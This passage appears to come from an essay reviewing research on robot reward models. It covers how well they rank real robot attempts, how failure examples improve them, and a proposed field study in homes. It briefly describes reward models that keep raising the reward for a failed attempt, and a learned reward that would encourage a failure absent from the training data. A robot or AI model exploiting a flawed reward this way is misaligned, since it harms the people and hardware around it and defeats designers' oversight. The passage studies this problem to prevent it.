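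The researchers tested three reward models on videos of real robots from RoboArena, a benchmark in which people score each attempt from 0 to 100. The models ranked pairs of attempts as people did 72–77% of the time for picking and placing objects, but only 52–62% of the time for using tools, compared with 50% for guessing. These figures include disagreement in either direction, so the evidence that the models' rewards were too high comes from individual videos. In one, a robot told to avoid a bowl knocked a lid into it, and all three models kept raising its reward.

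They then gave one of the models, which used GPT-5, examples of failures before it judged new attempts. Describing the failures in words hardly helped. Adding videos of them raised accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks, and adding a reward for each moment of the failure raised it by about 10% on the hardest tasks. The examples showed failures at the same task the model was about to judge, so we can't tell from this test whether seeing a failure at one task, such as spilled nuts, helps a model recognise a failure at another, such as a scratched table.

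Tian and colleagues consider the objection that reward models lack touch and force data, which is a larger version of the problem of limited camera views. They reply that people judged the same videos well without such data. Another objection is that a model's own uncertainty estimates could be used instead, but they doubt that anyone can calibrate how often a model wrongly approves failures without failures to test it on.

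Their argument about the gap is persuasive, but the feeding robot suggests that any collection of failures may leave out the ones that matter. Its training data included plenty of bad attempts, made by adding random actions to an expert's behaviour, and the reward model correctly gave spilled food a low score. But the data lacked the particular failure that the learned reward would encourage. Designers therefore need to keep collecting failures from the robot as it trains, when the risk to people and hardware is greatest.

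Tian and colleagues mostly ask researchers to stop discarding failures that already happen and to generate more in simulation, which adds little danger. Deliberate failures seem justified only where they would do little damage, such as spilling water on a broken laptop in a laboratory. For anything that could injure someone, the robot should keep its safety filter, and people can judge simulated failures instead, though simulations miss some of what happens on contact. A robot could also do without the missing data by avoiding whatever its training didn't cover, as in inverse reward design, but it would then refuse some harmless behaviour.

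### A comparison in people's homes

A field study could measure how far judgements transfer by placing the same model of robot arm in several dozen homes. Each resident would judge deliveries in person, videos of those deliveries, and videos of deliveries in a test kitchen, in random order. The researchers would repeat some questions to measure how often residents answer inconsistently. They would then train a separate reward on an equal number of answers from each of the three sets, and residents would rate the resulting deliveries in their home without knowing which reward the robot was using.

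If the reward from in-person judgements did better than the one from videos of the same deliveries, the cause would be the conditions of judging, since the behaviour was identical. If the reward from home videos did better than the one from kitchen videos, the cause would be what people saw. The researchers would then move the laptop and the furniture and repeat the ratings. A reward that did well before the move but badly afterwards would have learned the layout of the room. Residents in a random half of the homes would also give a reason for each choice, and those in a separate random half would also judge videos of staged failures. This would test both remedies with real people.
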